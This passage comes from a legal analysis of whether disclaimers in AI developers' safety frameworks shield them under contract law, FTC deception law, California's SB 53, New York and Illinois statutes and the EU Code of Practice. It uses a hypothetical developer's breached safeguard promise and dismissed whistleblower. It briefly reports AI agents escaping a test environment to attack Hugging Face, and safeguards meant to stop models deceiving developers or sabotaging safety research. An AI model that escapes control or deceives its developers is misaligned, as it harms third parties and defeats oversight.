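The employee could also reply that by 10 June they had already done what the promise invited. This would help even if the developer had given proper notice. Unlike the managers in *Asmus*, who had only kept working, this employee took a specific risk in reliance on a specific assurance. The Arizona court observed that an employer offering a day's pay for a day's work cannot cut the pay once the employee has done the work. Withdrawing protection from someone who has already made a report looks much the same, and section 2.06 preserves rights based on reasonable reliance. None of these cases involved a promise to protect people who report breaches, so the employee would be asking a court to extend them to that kind of promise.

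In *Demasse*, ITT also laid off the first three workers exactly ten days after changing its policy. The case is of limited help to the employee, however, because ITT added its change clause after making the promise, while the developer published both together on 1 March. The developer can therefore argue that the employee only ever had a promise that might change. The Arizona court's objection to an employer that revokes a protection and then dismisses the worker still applies, and it is especially strong here because a promise not to punish people for reporting matters only when the company would rather not keep it.

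Better notice would have helped the developer against some employees but perhaps not this one. Suppose it had emailed all staff on 10 June to say that the protection would end on 10 September. Under the California rule, an employee who reported a breach in October would probably have no claim under the old promise. The employee who reported on 2 June could still argue that the old promise covered that report, whether the developer dismissed them in June or October.

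## Whether the clause prevents a finding that consumers were misled

A clause on the last page of a policy saying that the policy creates no legal obligations will seldom prevent a finding that the company misled its customers. Under deception law, that finding depends on what the company led people to believe, so the clause helps the company only if it changes that belief.

The main federal rule is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive acts or practices. The FTC (1983) explained its test for deception in its *Policy Statement on Deception*, a letter to the chairman of a congressional committee. The letter drew its principles from earlier cases. Two commissioners dissented, but the FTC (2016) repeated the test in an enforcement policy. The law firm Arnold & Porter's commentary *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) predicts that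 the agency would also use it against AI companies.

### The three parts of the test

The FTC must show that a company's claim, omission or practice was likely to mislead, and that consumers acting reasonably would have drawn the false conclusion. It must also show that the point was material, meaning likely to affect what consumers chose or did.

The FTC does not have to show that the company actually deceived anyone. If a claim is express, such as "We never release a model before it meets our safety framework", the FTC takes its meaning from the words themselves. For an implied claim, the FTC considers the whole document, how its phrases fit together and the kind of transaction, and sometimes needs surveys or expert evidence as well. The label on Listerine mouthwash, for example, put "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" directly before a list of uses that included colds and sore throats.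 The FTC found that this placement implied that Listerine could cure, prevent or relieve colds because it killed germs.

A company can also mislead consumers by withholding a fact they need to avoid drawing a false conclusion from what it has told them. It does not have to publish everything that might interest them. An objective claim implies that the company has grounds for making it. If the invented developer never checked its releases against its framework, the sentence on its sales page could be deceptive even in a month when every release complied.

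The FTC does not hold companies responsible for every misunderstanding. In its example, an American bakery's use of the name "Danish pastry" is not deceptive just because a few people may think all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But a company can be liable for misleading a significant minority of reasonable consumers, and if a claim has two reasonable meanings, the company is liable for the false one. One subscriber might take "meets our safety framework" to mean that each model has passed fixed tests, while another takes it to mean that the developer follows a policy it may revise. If both readings are reasonable, the developer has to make sure that both are true.

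The FTC presumes that an express claim is material, because a business usually advertises what it believes consumers care about. It also presumes materiality for claims that the seller knew or should have known were false, and for claims that significantly involve health or safety. The company may offer evidence to rebut these presumptions. The agency treats materiality and injury as the same concept, since people who would have chosen differently without the deception have probably suffered some harm. This removes a difficulty the subscribers faced in contract law, where they had to show how much less the product was worth without safeguard Y.

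Because the FTC brings the case itself, no subscriber has to prove that they read the framework and accepted an offer in it. The agency also does not have to prove intent to deceive.

### Why small print seldom corrects a misleading claim

The FTC judges a claim by its net impression. A court described this method as looking at "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". A company can therefore mislead people with sentences that are each accurate, and an accurate qualification does little to correct a misleading impression if hardly anyone sees it.

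The FTC's 1983 statement gives examples of disclaimers that failed. Giant Food put one in the fine print of its advertisements, and the FTC agreed with a finding that very few readers would bother to read it. Peacock Buick, a car seller, stated in its contracts that buyers did not need credit life insurance to obtain financing, but its staff had deceived some customers into ignoring the warning. Listerine's maker conceded that its product did not absolutely prevent colds but promised that users would have fewer of them. The FTC held that this pro forma concession did not correct the false message.

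A federal appeals court applied the same approach in January 2026 to Corpay, a payments company formerly called FleetCor. Mondaq's *FTC Updates (September 14–25, 2026)* (2026) recounts the FTC's allegations that the company misrepresented to small businesses the savings from its fuel cards and charged hidden fees totalling hundreds of millions of dollars. The Eleventh Circuit (2026) called the evidence against Corpay "overwhelming" and upheld a judgment entered against the company without a trial.

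Corpay had relied partly on small print. According to a summary by Casemine, a legal research site, the disclaimers often cancelled the headline promise, were hard to read, or introduced undefined terms such as "Level 3" and "good standing". In September 2026 the FTC announced a settlement order with a $100 million judgment against the company and its chief executive. The money will pay for redress to customers.

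Fine print is sometimes enough to qualify a claim in an advertisement. Litton Industries advertised a survey of service technicians and disclosed in fine print that it covered only agencies Litton had authorised. The FTC found that this did not adequately correct the headline. But it accepted another fine-print note, "Litton and one other brand", because that qualification had only limited relevance. In a case about a contest, the body of an advertisement corrected a possibly misleading headline because nobody could enter without reading it. The hypothetical developer could not rely on the contest case, since a subscriber can pay $20 without opening the framework.

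### What an adequate disclosure requires

A qualifying disclosure has to be legible and understandable. In deciding whether it is good enough, the FTC asks:

- how clear the main claim is;
- how conspicuous the qualification is;
- how important the omitted information is;
- whether consumers could find that information elsewhere;
- how familiar the public is with the product.

Most subscribers to an AI service are unlikely to correct a misleading safety claim for themselves, because they may use the product every day without knowing what a capability threshold is.

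A seller that first attracts a buyer with a deceptive claim may have broken the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying. A correction in a separate document that subscribers open after signing up would come even later. The order against Corpay is stricter than the general standard. It requires disclosures to be unavoidable in digital interfaces, according to JD Supra's *Eleventh Circuit Affirms FTC Injunction Requiring Express Informed Consent for Fees*. That order does not bind AI developers, but it indicates what the FTC may ask for after it wins a case.

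Even a prominent disclaimer may not correct a false claim. *False Ad Suit Shows Need for Clear, Conspicuous Disclosure*, an article by the law firm Carlton Fields about the Corpay decision, notes that even a clear and conspicuous disclosure should not contradict the main claim. The developer could not safely keep "We never release a model before it meets our safety framework" and add "except when we decide otherwise" in bold. It would do better to rewrite the sentence as "We test every model against our safety framework, but we sometimes release one that does not meet it."

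The FTC has occasionally gone too far in rejecting qualifying language. It once ruled that no additional wording could stop the slogan "Instant Tax Refund" from misleading consumers, but a federal appeals court reversed that ruling in 1976. A company therefore has some room to explain a striking phrase, but it must judge for itself whether the explanation is prominent enough. The Legal 500's *New FTC Rule Guidance Program Offers Businesses Answers—and Risks* (2026) reports that agency staff now answer some questions about ambiguous rules but will not decide whether a particular disclosure is "clear and conspicuous".

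### A clause that denies a promise but not a fact

These cases are an imperfect match for a no-obligation clause. Listerine's concession was about what the product did, whereas "This document creates no obligations" is about the reader's legal rights and gives no information about how the developer releases its models.

That difference strengthens a case about present practice. A disclaimer can correct a false belief only if it supplies the missing fact. Someone who believes that every released model above threshold X has safeguard Y, and then reads that the document creates no obligations, has no reason to change their mind. This would be true even if the clause were in large type on the first page, so the FTC would need to argue only that the clause left the false belief in place.

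The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's and Amazon's present-tense statements about their safeguards, although both statements are worded so loosely that they would be hard to prove false.

The difference weakens a case about a promise for the future, where the clause is directly relevant because a reader who has seen it knows that the developer has not bound itself. The FTC also can't use the argument it made against Listerine's maker, that the concession conflicted with the rest of the message, because a developer can consistently announce a plan and decline to be legally bound by it.

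Broken promises can be deceptive, and the 1983 statement lists failure to perform promised services as an example. But the cases it cites for this involved warranties, guarantees and service terms, including one in which a seller claimed "immediate and prompt" delivery but did not consistently provide it. A safety commitment accompanied by an express denial of obligation is less like an ordinary guarantee, especially if readers could easily see the denial.

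The clause does not protect a developer that never had the plan it described. Under the 1983 statement, even an opinion is actionable if the speaker does not honestly hold it, and the FTC could make the same argument about a stated intention.

A change clause gives slightly more warning, because readers can see from it that the rule may change. But as the Gateway Learning case showed, it does not excuse conduct that contradicts the version still on the website.

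### Where the developer has a good defence

The developer could have protected itself best by telling readers, beside its promise, that the safeguard might be missing. For example, it could have written, "We may release a model above threshold X without safeguard Y, and will announce it here on the same day." The developer would then have to make the announcement, and the promise would lose much of its value as advertising, but the FTC would find it difficult to show that a reasonable reader had misunderstood.

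An expert readership can also help the company. The FTC judges a statement aimed at a particular group by how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. Its example is prescription drug advertising to doctors. Researchers and policy specialists who read safety frameworks probably know that companies revise them often, and they are more likely than ordinary consumers to notice the difference between "we will" and "we aim to".

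However, expertise does not reveal facts that the company does not disclose. A specialist reading the framework on 5 June could understand every qualification in it and still not know that the new model lacked safeguard Y. A company also cannot assume that its business customers are specialists. Corpay's argument about customer sophistication largely failed because most of its customers were small businesses, not the largest corporations.

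The developer could also argue that its safety claim did not affect purchases. Because the presumption of materiality is rebuttable, it might offer a survey in which subscribers ranked speed and price far above safety, or figures showing that sign-ups did not change when it added the claim to the sales page. The FTC could answer with its own survey, or with evidence that people paid more for this product than for a comparable one without the safety claim. The FTC would not have to show that their preference was sensible, because it takes consumers' preferences as given.

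If the developer honestly changed its plans in May, it has a good defence to the charge that it lied on 1 March. That defence does not cover statements it left online after they became false. Even if the employee who wrote the sales page in March was sincere, by 2 June new subscribers were reading a false description of the company's practice.

Good faith can matter more for individual executives than for their companies. In the Corpay case, the Eleventh Circuit held the company liable on every count but sent one advertising count against its chief executive back to the lower court, because the FTC had not established that he had the necessary knowledge.

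The FTC generally does not challenge "puffing", exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously, so it would be unlikely to challenge vague praise such as "we care deeply about safety". But it refused to treat "electronic miracle" as puffing when a seller used the phrase for a television antenna, because the surrounding claims encouraged people to believe it. The sentence on the invented sales page is much more specific than either phrase, since it refers to an actual document and describes what the company never does.

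The FTC also looks closely before suing over cheap products that people buy often and can easily evaluate, since their sellers depend on repeat business. A $20 monthly subscription is cheap and bought often, but a subscriber has little chance of evaluating a safeguard against rare, severe misuse. They could be satisfied with the service for years without learning whether the safeguard existed.

### The FTC's 2026 proposal on AI accuracy

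In July 2026 the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement about AI companies that steer their systems' answers toward undisclosed ideological objectives. President Trump had ordered the agency in December 2025 to write one. The statement's premise is that AI companies have told consumers, explicitly and implicitly, that their systems aim to give accurate answers that serve the user's purpose. On this theory, a company that secretly trains a model to pursue something else may be deceiving its users.

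As Arnold & Porter explain, the agency distinguishes deliberate steering from "hallucinations", the false answers that models give because of technical limitations. It does not regard hallucinations as deceptive in themselves, but it may object if the company misrepresents how often they occur.

The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) accepts that truthful statements about a model's aims may prevent deception. Those statements "would need to make clear" that the company is prioritising objectives other than the ones consumers requested or would expect. A disclosure buried in the terms of service, or a single prominent notice that later marketing obscures, may not be enough. The further an objective departs from what users expect, the more persistent and prominent the disclosure has to be.

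The hypothetical developer's clause would fall well short of that standard, since subscribers can't learn from it what the developer has chosen to do. But the proposal covers a model's answers, not whether a company followed its own rules before releasing the model. It is indirectly relevant to safety frameworks, as an indication of how much weight the FTC now gives to a disclaimer in a document that consumers rarely read.

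It also indicates that the agency takes short marketing phrases seriously. The representations it quotes include Anthropic's description of Claude as trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure". A developer that denies obligations in its framework but advertises safety elsewhere should expect the FTC to consider the advertising too.

#### Objections to the proposal

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three digital rights groups, asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They argue that no AI model starts out neutral and accurate, because its developer has to choose which answers to reward and how the model should behave before it is useful. Individual facts in an answer may be right or wrong, but the groups see no clear way to call a whole model accurate. *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026), a commentary by the law firm ZwillGen, also argues that the agency misunderstands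 how companies build these systems.

The groups also consider the proposal an unconstitutional restriction on speech. They compare it to a federal agency telling newspapers to change their editorial practices or print a disclaimer about their ideology. They say the agency has taken a side by citing the pursuit of "so-called 'equity'" as an example of an objective that may suppress accuracy. Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to answer that it is policing misleading commercial statements, not editorial judgment.

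Their objection about evidence fits the deception test most closely. The FTC asserts that consumers do not expect undisclosed ideological objectives, but it cites no survey, study or complaint data, even as it reminds companies that they must substantiate their own claims. Under the 1983 statement, the agency may presume some consumer beliefs but sometimes needs proof. In an earlier case, the FTC dismissed its own complaint against a seller of unmarked crafts in Alaska because its lawyers had not shown that buyers assumed the crafts were handmade by Alaska Natives. People may well expect AI systems to be free of ideology, but that seems no more obvious than the assumption about the crafts.

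The groups also object to the remedy. A company that makes a false claim can usually comply by dropping the claim. The groups argue that the proposal would instead require a company to redesign its model to match the FTC's interpretation of its marketing, or publish a statement about its own ideology.

Most of these objections would not help the invented developer. The groups accept that section 5 covers claims about what an AI product can do, and they cite FTC cases about an AI-text detector's accuracy, a chatbot that was supposed to replace a lawyer, and AI-powered weapons screening. None of those cases concerned a safety framework, but the sentence on the sales page is an express claim. The FTC would therefore not need to guess what consumers expect, and the developer could comply by removing the sentence.

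Under the proposal, a company accused of secretly steering its model might cite its safety framework as evidence that it had disclosed its aims. If it were later accused of misdescribing its safeguards, it could then hardly argue that no reasonable person relied on the framework.

#### Its legal status

The FTC published the policy statement in the Federal Register as a proposal, with no effective date. The comment period closed on 31 July 2026, and the agency does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December.

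Adopting the policy statement would not make it binding law. As Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF point out, a policy statement can explain how the FTC intends to enforce section 5 but cannot create new duties, and courts decide for themselves what the statute means. The FTC also suggests that federal law may override state laws that require undisclosed steering. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, finds the statement's theory of deception fairly aggressive but sees no meaningful argument for overriding state law.

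The FTC is taking a similar approach to disclosure in other areas. GALA's *FTC Targets Undisclosed Personalized Pricing Practices* (2026), a December report by advertising lawyers, describes a draft policy that encourages retailers to disclose clearly when they use personal data to set an individual's price.

### Applying the test to the sales page

The sales page is the stronger basis for a case against the invented developer. The claim on it became false on 1 June. That claim is express and concerns safety, so the FTC would presume it was material.

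The no-obligation clause would do little to change the net impression. It is not on the sales page. A subscriber who followed a link to the framework and read to the end would learn only that the document creates no obligations, and would still believe that the developer had not released a model in breach of the framework.

After 10 June, the developer might argue that the sentence is true again because the model complies with the amended framework. That argument depends on an unnatural reading of "never". A reasonable consumer would assume that the developer checks each model against rules already in place, not against rules it rewrites nine days after the release. The sentence also covers the June release, which did not meet the framework at the time.

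The developer's 40,000 subscribers pay $800,000 a month in total. If the false sentence stayed online from 1 June to 31 August, they would pay $2.4 million in that time. This figure doesn't measure the harm, because many subscribers may never have seen the page and some who saw it would have subscribed anyway.

The clearest cases are people who joined after 1 June. If 2,000 people joined that month, the claim was already false when they paid a total of $40,000 for their first month. Earlier subscribers joined when it was still true, but they decide every month whether to keep paying. The FTC considers effects on conduct other than the original purchase, so it could argue that the false claim discouraged some of them from cancelling. If a reliable survey found that a quarter of all subscribers had seen the sentence and would have cancelled had they known the truth, the claim would have influenced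 10,000 people, who pay a total of $200,000 a month.

Offering refunds would not make the claim true. The FTC has held that a money-back guarantee is no defence to deceptive advertising, although honouring the guarantee may affect whether the agency prosecutes. The developer could have avoided most of the problem by removing the sentence before the release, or by telling subscribers on the same page that the new model lacked safeguard Y.

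### Applying the test to the framework

The framework is harder to challenge as deceptive, partly because of its audience. The FTC's 2016 enforcement policy covers only commercial speech within the agency's authority, and the developer could argue that a technical policy written for researchers and governments is not advertising. The sales page weakens that argument because it uses the framework to sell the product. The FTC considers the whole course of dealing with a customer, so it could examine the two documents together.

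The promise about safeguard Y concerns the future, so the FTC would have a weak case that the March text was deceptive when the developer published it. The case would be much stronger if internal records showed that the developer had already scheduled the June release.

Between 1 and 10 June, the framework was misleading in a simpler way, because a reader would reasonably infer that the developer's current models complied with it when one of them did not. The clause did not disclose this noncompliance. However, if few consumers read the framework during those nine days, the FTC might see little reason to bring a case on that document alone.

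After the developer deleted the promise on 10 June, the framework no longer contained the false implication. It could still mislead by omission if the sales page led people to expect the old safeguard, because they would need to know it was gone. The deletion would not correct the sales page itself.

The promise not to punish staff adds little to a consumer case. It probably influenced few subscriptions, and the developer had withdrawn it from the framework before dismissing the employee on 20 June.

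## Laws that require a developer to follow its published framework

A statute can require developers to publish a framework and follow it. Because the duty comes from the statute, a disclaimer in the framework cannot remove it. The duty also does not depend on what readers understood, which largely determines a framework's effect in contract and deception law. California's SB 53 has imposed such a duty on the largest AI developers since 1 January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027.

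### What SB 53 requires

The Act, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It requires a framework only from "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

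The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the Act defines narrowly as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading the control of its developer or user. A company's promises about privacy or bias would probably fall outside the Act even if they appeared in the same document.

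A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and updates to the framework. The Act does not prescribe specific thresholds or safeguards, so a developer may choose weak rules, but it must follow them.

The developer may also change its commitments. Within 30 days of a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification. Nobody has to approve the justification, and the Act sets no standard for it. Anthropic, which endorsed the law, wrote shortly before it took effect that developers would no longer be able to abandon such commitments "quietly". A developer can still abandon a commitment if it announces the change and gives a reason.

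The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements, except for a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The exception requires both good faith and reasonableness, so it might not cover an executive who sincerely announced, without checking, that every release complied with the framework.

| Duty | Who owes it | Sanction in the Act |
|---|---|---|
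| Publish a framework and comply with it | Large frontier developers | Civil penalty |
| Publish and justify material changes within 30 days | Large frontier developers | Civil penalty |
| Make no false statement about complying with the framework | Large frontier developers | Civil penalty |
| Make no false statement about catastrophic risk or its management | All frontier developers | Civil penalty, for large developers only |
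| Do not retaliate against safety staff who report violations or catastrophic dangers | All frontier developers | Lawsuit by the employee |

The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. Private parties cannot sue under the Act for noncompliance, although whistleblowers can sue over retaliation, according to a law firm's summary in the National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The Act leaves other legal remedies in place, so customers keep any contract or deception claims they already had.

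### Separate documents for the law and for company policy

OpenAI and Anthropic each keep one document for legal compliance and another for their own policy. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced its SB 53 document, the Frontier Governance Framework, and called the older Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach, which includes practices that go beyond the law. The new document applies relevant parts of that approach to specific regulatory duties. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. The company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy may differ from what regulators require.

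A no-obligation clause in the compliance document would give a developer little defense against the Attorney General, since a company cannot exempt itself from a statute by writing that it is not bound. The clause might count against the developer, which would have to explain how it was implementing a document it claimed to be free to ignore. The clause could still help against private claimants, such as an employee or customer suing for breach of contract, because SB 53 does not turn a framework into a contract.

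A non-binding clause keeps more of its effect in a voluntary policy than in a framework published under SB 53. If Anthropic abandoned a safeguard that appeared only in its Responsible Scaling Policy, it could argue that it had not broken its SB 53 framework. The Attorney General could reply that the Act defines a framework by its content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Anthropic's and OpenAI's voluntary policies both seem to fit that definition. OpenAI gives the Attorney General's argument some support by writing that its two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices" and by referring readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how it governs releases.

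The companies probably have the better argument. The Act requires "a" framework on ten subjects, and a developer that publishes one and identifies it as its framework appears to have met that requirement. If the duty to comply covered every safety document, developers would also have a reason to publish less.

The ban on false statements is broader than the duty to comply because it covers what a developer says anywhere about managing catastrophic risk, including in a voluntary policy or on a sales page. As in deception law, a disclaimer of legal bindingness does not excuse a false description of current practice, but it may help a developer that sincerely announced a plan and later dropped it.

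### The allegations against OpenAI

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has publicly accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 twice. The first accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI had not yet published its governance framework, so the dispute was about the Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports Midas's argument that a "high" rating required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research. Midas said OpenAI did not appear to have implemented them.

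OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests had not found that ability in GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

OpenAI set out this reading in the safety report that accompanied the model. A rule does little to restrain a developer that can decide what the rule means on the day of the release, and Midas argued that OpenAI should have clarified the text beforehand. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not think the wording was ambiguous. But if a court found that it was, the Attorney General would find it harder to prove that OpenAI had failed to comply.

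Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports a second accusation in September, in which Midas alleged at least three violations since the start of the year. The governance framework sets out tiers of risk, but Midas said OpenAI had published neither tiers nor an assessment of the risk of losing control for GPT-5.6, its preview version or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance and pointed to its published safety reports, in which it had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework. According to Midas, that framework does not include an assessment for loss of control.

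The governance framework's wording weakens the complaint about missing tiers. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks "where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers", and it has not defined any tiers for harmful manipulation, one of the four categories. The complaint about loss of control is stronger, because OpenAI wrote that it currently estimates the severity and probability of that harm. SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, including the results, no later than when it releases a new model. OpenAI should therefore have published a summary of any such assessment it made for GPT-6 Astra. If it made none, it would have to explain why it departed from the practice it had described.

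### Cautious wording in place of a disclaimer

Phrases like "where appropriate and practicable" can now limit a company's obligations much as a disclaimer once did. OpenAI also writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", which would remain true if it consulted nobody. A disclaimer tries to remove the legal force of a firm promise, but this does not work against a statute that requires compliance. With a verb like "may", the company makes no firm promise for the state to enforce.

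Midas's founder, Tyler Johnston, described SB 53 as asking companies to adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and communicate honestly about it. Because a company chooses its own commitments and can now face a penalty for breaking a firm one, its lawyers have a reason to prefer "may" to "will". OpenAI did not necessarily choose its wording for this reason. Flexible wording could also reflect how quickly methods of testing AI models change, and the governance framework still contains firm statements, such as that OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable.

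The requirement to describe an approach to each of the ten subjects puts some limit on how vague a framework can be. A developer that wrote only about what it "may" do might not meet that requirement. Even then, the Attorney General would have to prove that the document was inadequate, which is harder than proving that the developer broke a promise about a named safeguard.

### Enforcement under older laws

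California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, does not appear to have sought a penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026, but he has sued OpenAI under older laws. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, the state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

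That allegation resembles an SB 53 claim, but the complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. That is a small fraction of the SB 53 maximum, but a court could find many more violations. The state can also use OpenAI's public assurances as evidence without showing that they belonged to its official SB 53 framework.

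In *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. The company said it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the incident.

Four private advocacy organisations used the same law to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies in November 2026. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the developers are building dangerous systems they cannot reliably control. The organisations want a court order rather than the penalties that SB 53 reserves for the Attorney General.

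### New York, Illinois and federal pre-emption

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the Act uses the same computing power and revenue thresholds as SB 53. Large developers must publish and implement a framework, review it at least once a year and register with a new state office. New York has opened its registration portal, and its Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026.

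The New York law is stricter than California's in some respects. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, though both states require faster reports when lives are at imminent risk. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul is considering a requirement for emergency shutdown mechanisms, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026).

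Illinois SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers reports that it contains similar requirements and adds independent audits of safety compliance. An audit could expose violations that an outside group like Midas cannot see, because an auditor can ask for internal records. It would be less useful if the framework is vague, since the auditor would still be measuring the company against its own rules. California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, but Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that neither requires developers to be audited.

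Federal law could displace these state laws, a result called pre-emption. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that discourages state regulation of AI. In Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, objects that the federal government is declining to regulate AI while telling the states not to regulate it either.

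An executive order alone cannot repeal a state statute, and Congress does not appear to have overridden SB 53 as of early December 2026. The federal government has so far relied partly on voluntary commitments. In autumn 2026, the heads of several large AI companies signed an accord with Trump that calls for "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. If Congress overrode SB 53 without creating a similar duty, the disclaimers in developers' frameworks would matter more again.

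### The EU Code of Practice

In the European Union, the AI Act sets the legal duties, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers one way to show that they meet them. Independent experts drafted the Code, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary. A developer that signs the chapter on safety and security agrees to write, implement and update a safety framework for its most capable models. It also agrees to assess their risks before release, give regulators a report on each model, and report serious incidents. A developer that does not sign must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does. Calling a framework "voluntary" would not release either developer from the Act.

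The published text may not be the whole framework. OpenAI describes its governance framework as the public summary of the safety framework it maintains under the Code, so regulators may be able to hold it to details its customers have never seen. OpenAI also commits to drawing up and carrying out a remediation plan if it finds it has not followed its framework under the Code. SB 53 has no equivalent requirement.

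The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine their developers until 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The June release under SB 53

The invented developer earns $9.6 million a year from subscriptions, far below SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million. Suppose, then, that a parent company brings the group's revenue above that threshold and that the model exceeds the computing threshold. Suppose also that capability threshold X marks a catastrophic risk and that the developer published the framework to comply with the law.

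The developer failed to comply with its own framework by releasing the model on 1 June without safeguard Y. The penalty for that one violation would depend on its severity, up to a maximum of $1 million. The disclaimer on the last page is no defence, because the duty to comply comes from the Act. The change clause does not help either if the developer first changed the text on 10 June.

The developer might try to use the 30-day period for publishing changes by claiming that its executives had dropped the requirement for safeguard Y on 31 May, which would give it until 30 June to publish the new text. SB 53 does not explicitly address whether a change takes effect before the developer publishes it. The Attorney General could answer that the Act requires a developer to publish the framework it follows, and that secret amendments would defeat the purpose of that requirement. The developer would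 also need records showing that it made the decision before the release, and it would still have to publish a justification.

The sentence on the sales page could be a separate violation, because it became a false statement about compliance on 1 June. The developer would have trouble claiming good faith after the employee reported the breach on 2 June. Failing to publish a justification for the 10 June deletion by 10 July would be a third violation. The maximum penalty for all three would be $3 million, or at most 0.6% of the group's annual revenue. The state might recover more under the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted each of 2,000 subscribers who joined in June as a separate violation, a penalty of $2,500 per violation would total $5 million.

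SB 53 could help the employee more than any contract claim, provided their job involved assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Act prohibits a developer from retaliating against such an employee for telling a manager or the Attorney General about a violation, if the employee had reasonable cause to believe it had occurred. This would cover a safety tester but probably not a sales representative, who might instead have protection under an older California whistleblower law.

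The employee would only have to show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The developer would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. Deleting the promise not to punish staff would not remove this protection, because it comes from the Act. The Act would also protect safety staff at developers with less than $500 million in revenue, even though those developers would not have to publish a framework.

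## What people understand when they read a disclaimer

Most studies find that disclaimers do little to change what people believe about a product, a company or their own legal position. Notices that state a specific fact tend to work better than general warnings. A disclaimer can have a much stronger effect after something has gone wrong, because people who discover fine print that goes against them often conclude that they have no right to complain.

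The research covers employees, shoppers, web users and small investors. No published experiment appears to have tested a non-binding clause in an AI safety framework, so the evidence on such clauses is indirect.

### What people assume before they read

Readers already have beliefs about the law, and a disclaimer may not change them. In 1996 the legal scholar Pauline Kim asked 337 people who were claiming unemployment benefits in St. Louis, Missouri, whether various dismissals were lawful. The employees in the questions had no contract, so Missouri employers could dismiss them at will. Even so, 82% of respondents thought it unlawful to dismiss someone to hire a cheaper replacement, and 89% thought it unlawful to dismiss someone out of personal dislike.

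Kim then repeated the question about the cheaper replacement, adding a statement by the employer. In one version, the personnel manual reserved the right to dismiss employees "at any time, for any reason, with or without cause". Respondents saw this sentence, and 63% still thought the dismissal was unlawful. Of the 277 people who had answered wrongly the first time, 74% gave the same wrong answer.

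A promise had more influence on the 60 people who had known the rule. Of these people, 58% changed their answer to "unlawful" when the manual promised that employees would be dismissed only for "just and sufficient cause", although Missouri courts do not treat such a manual as a contract.

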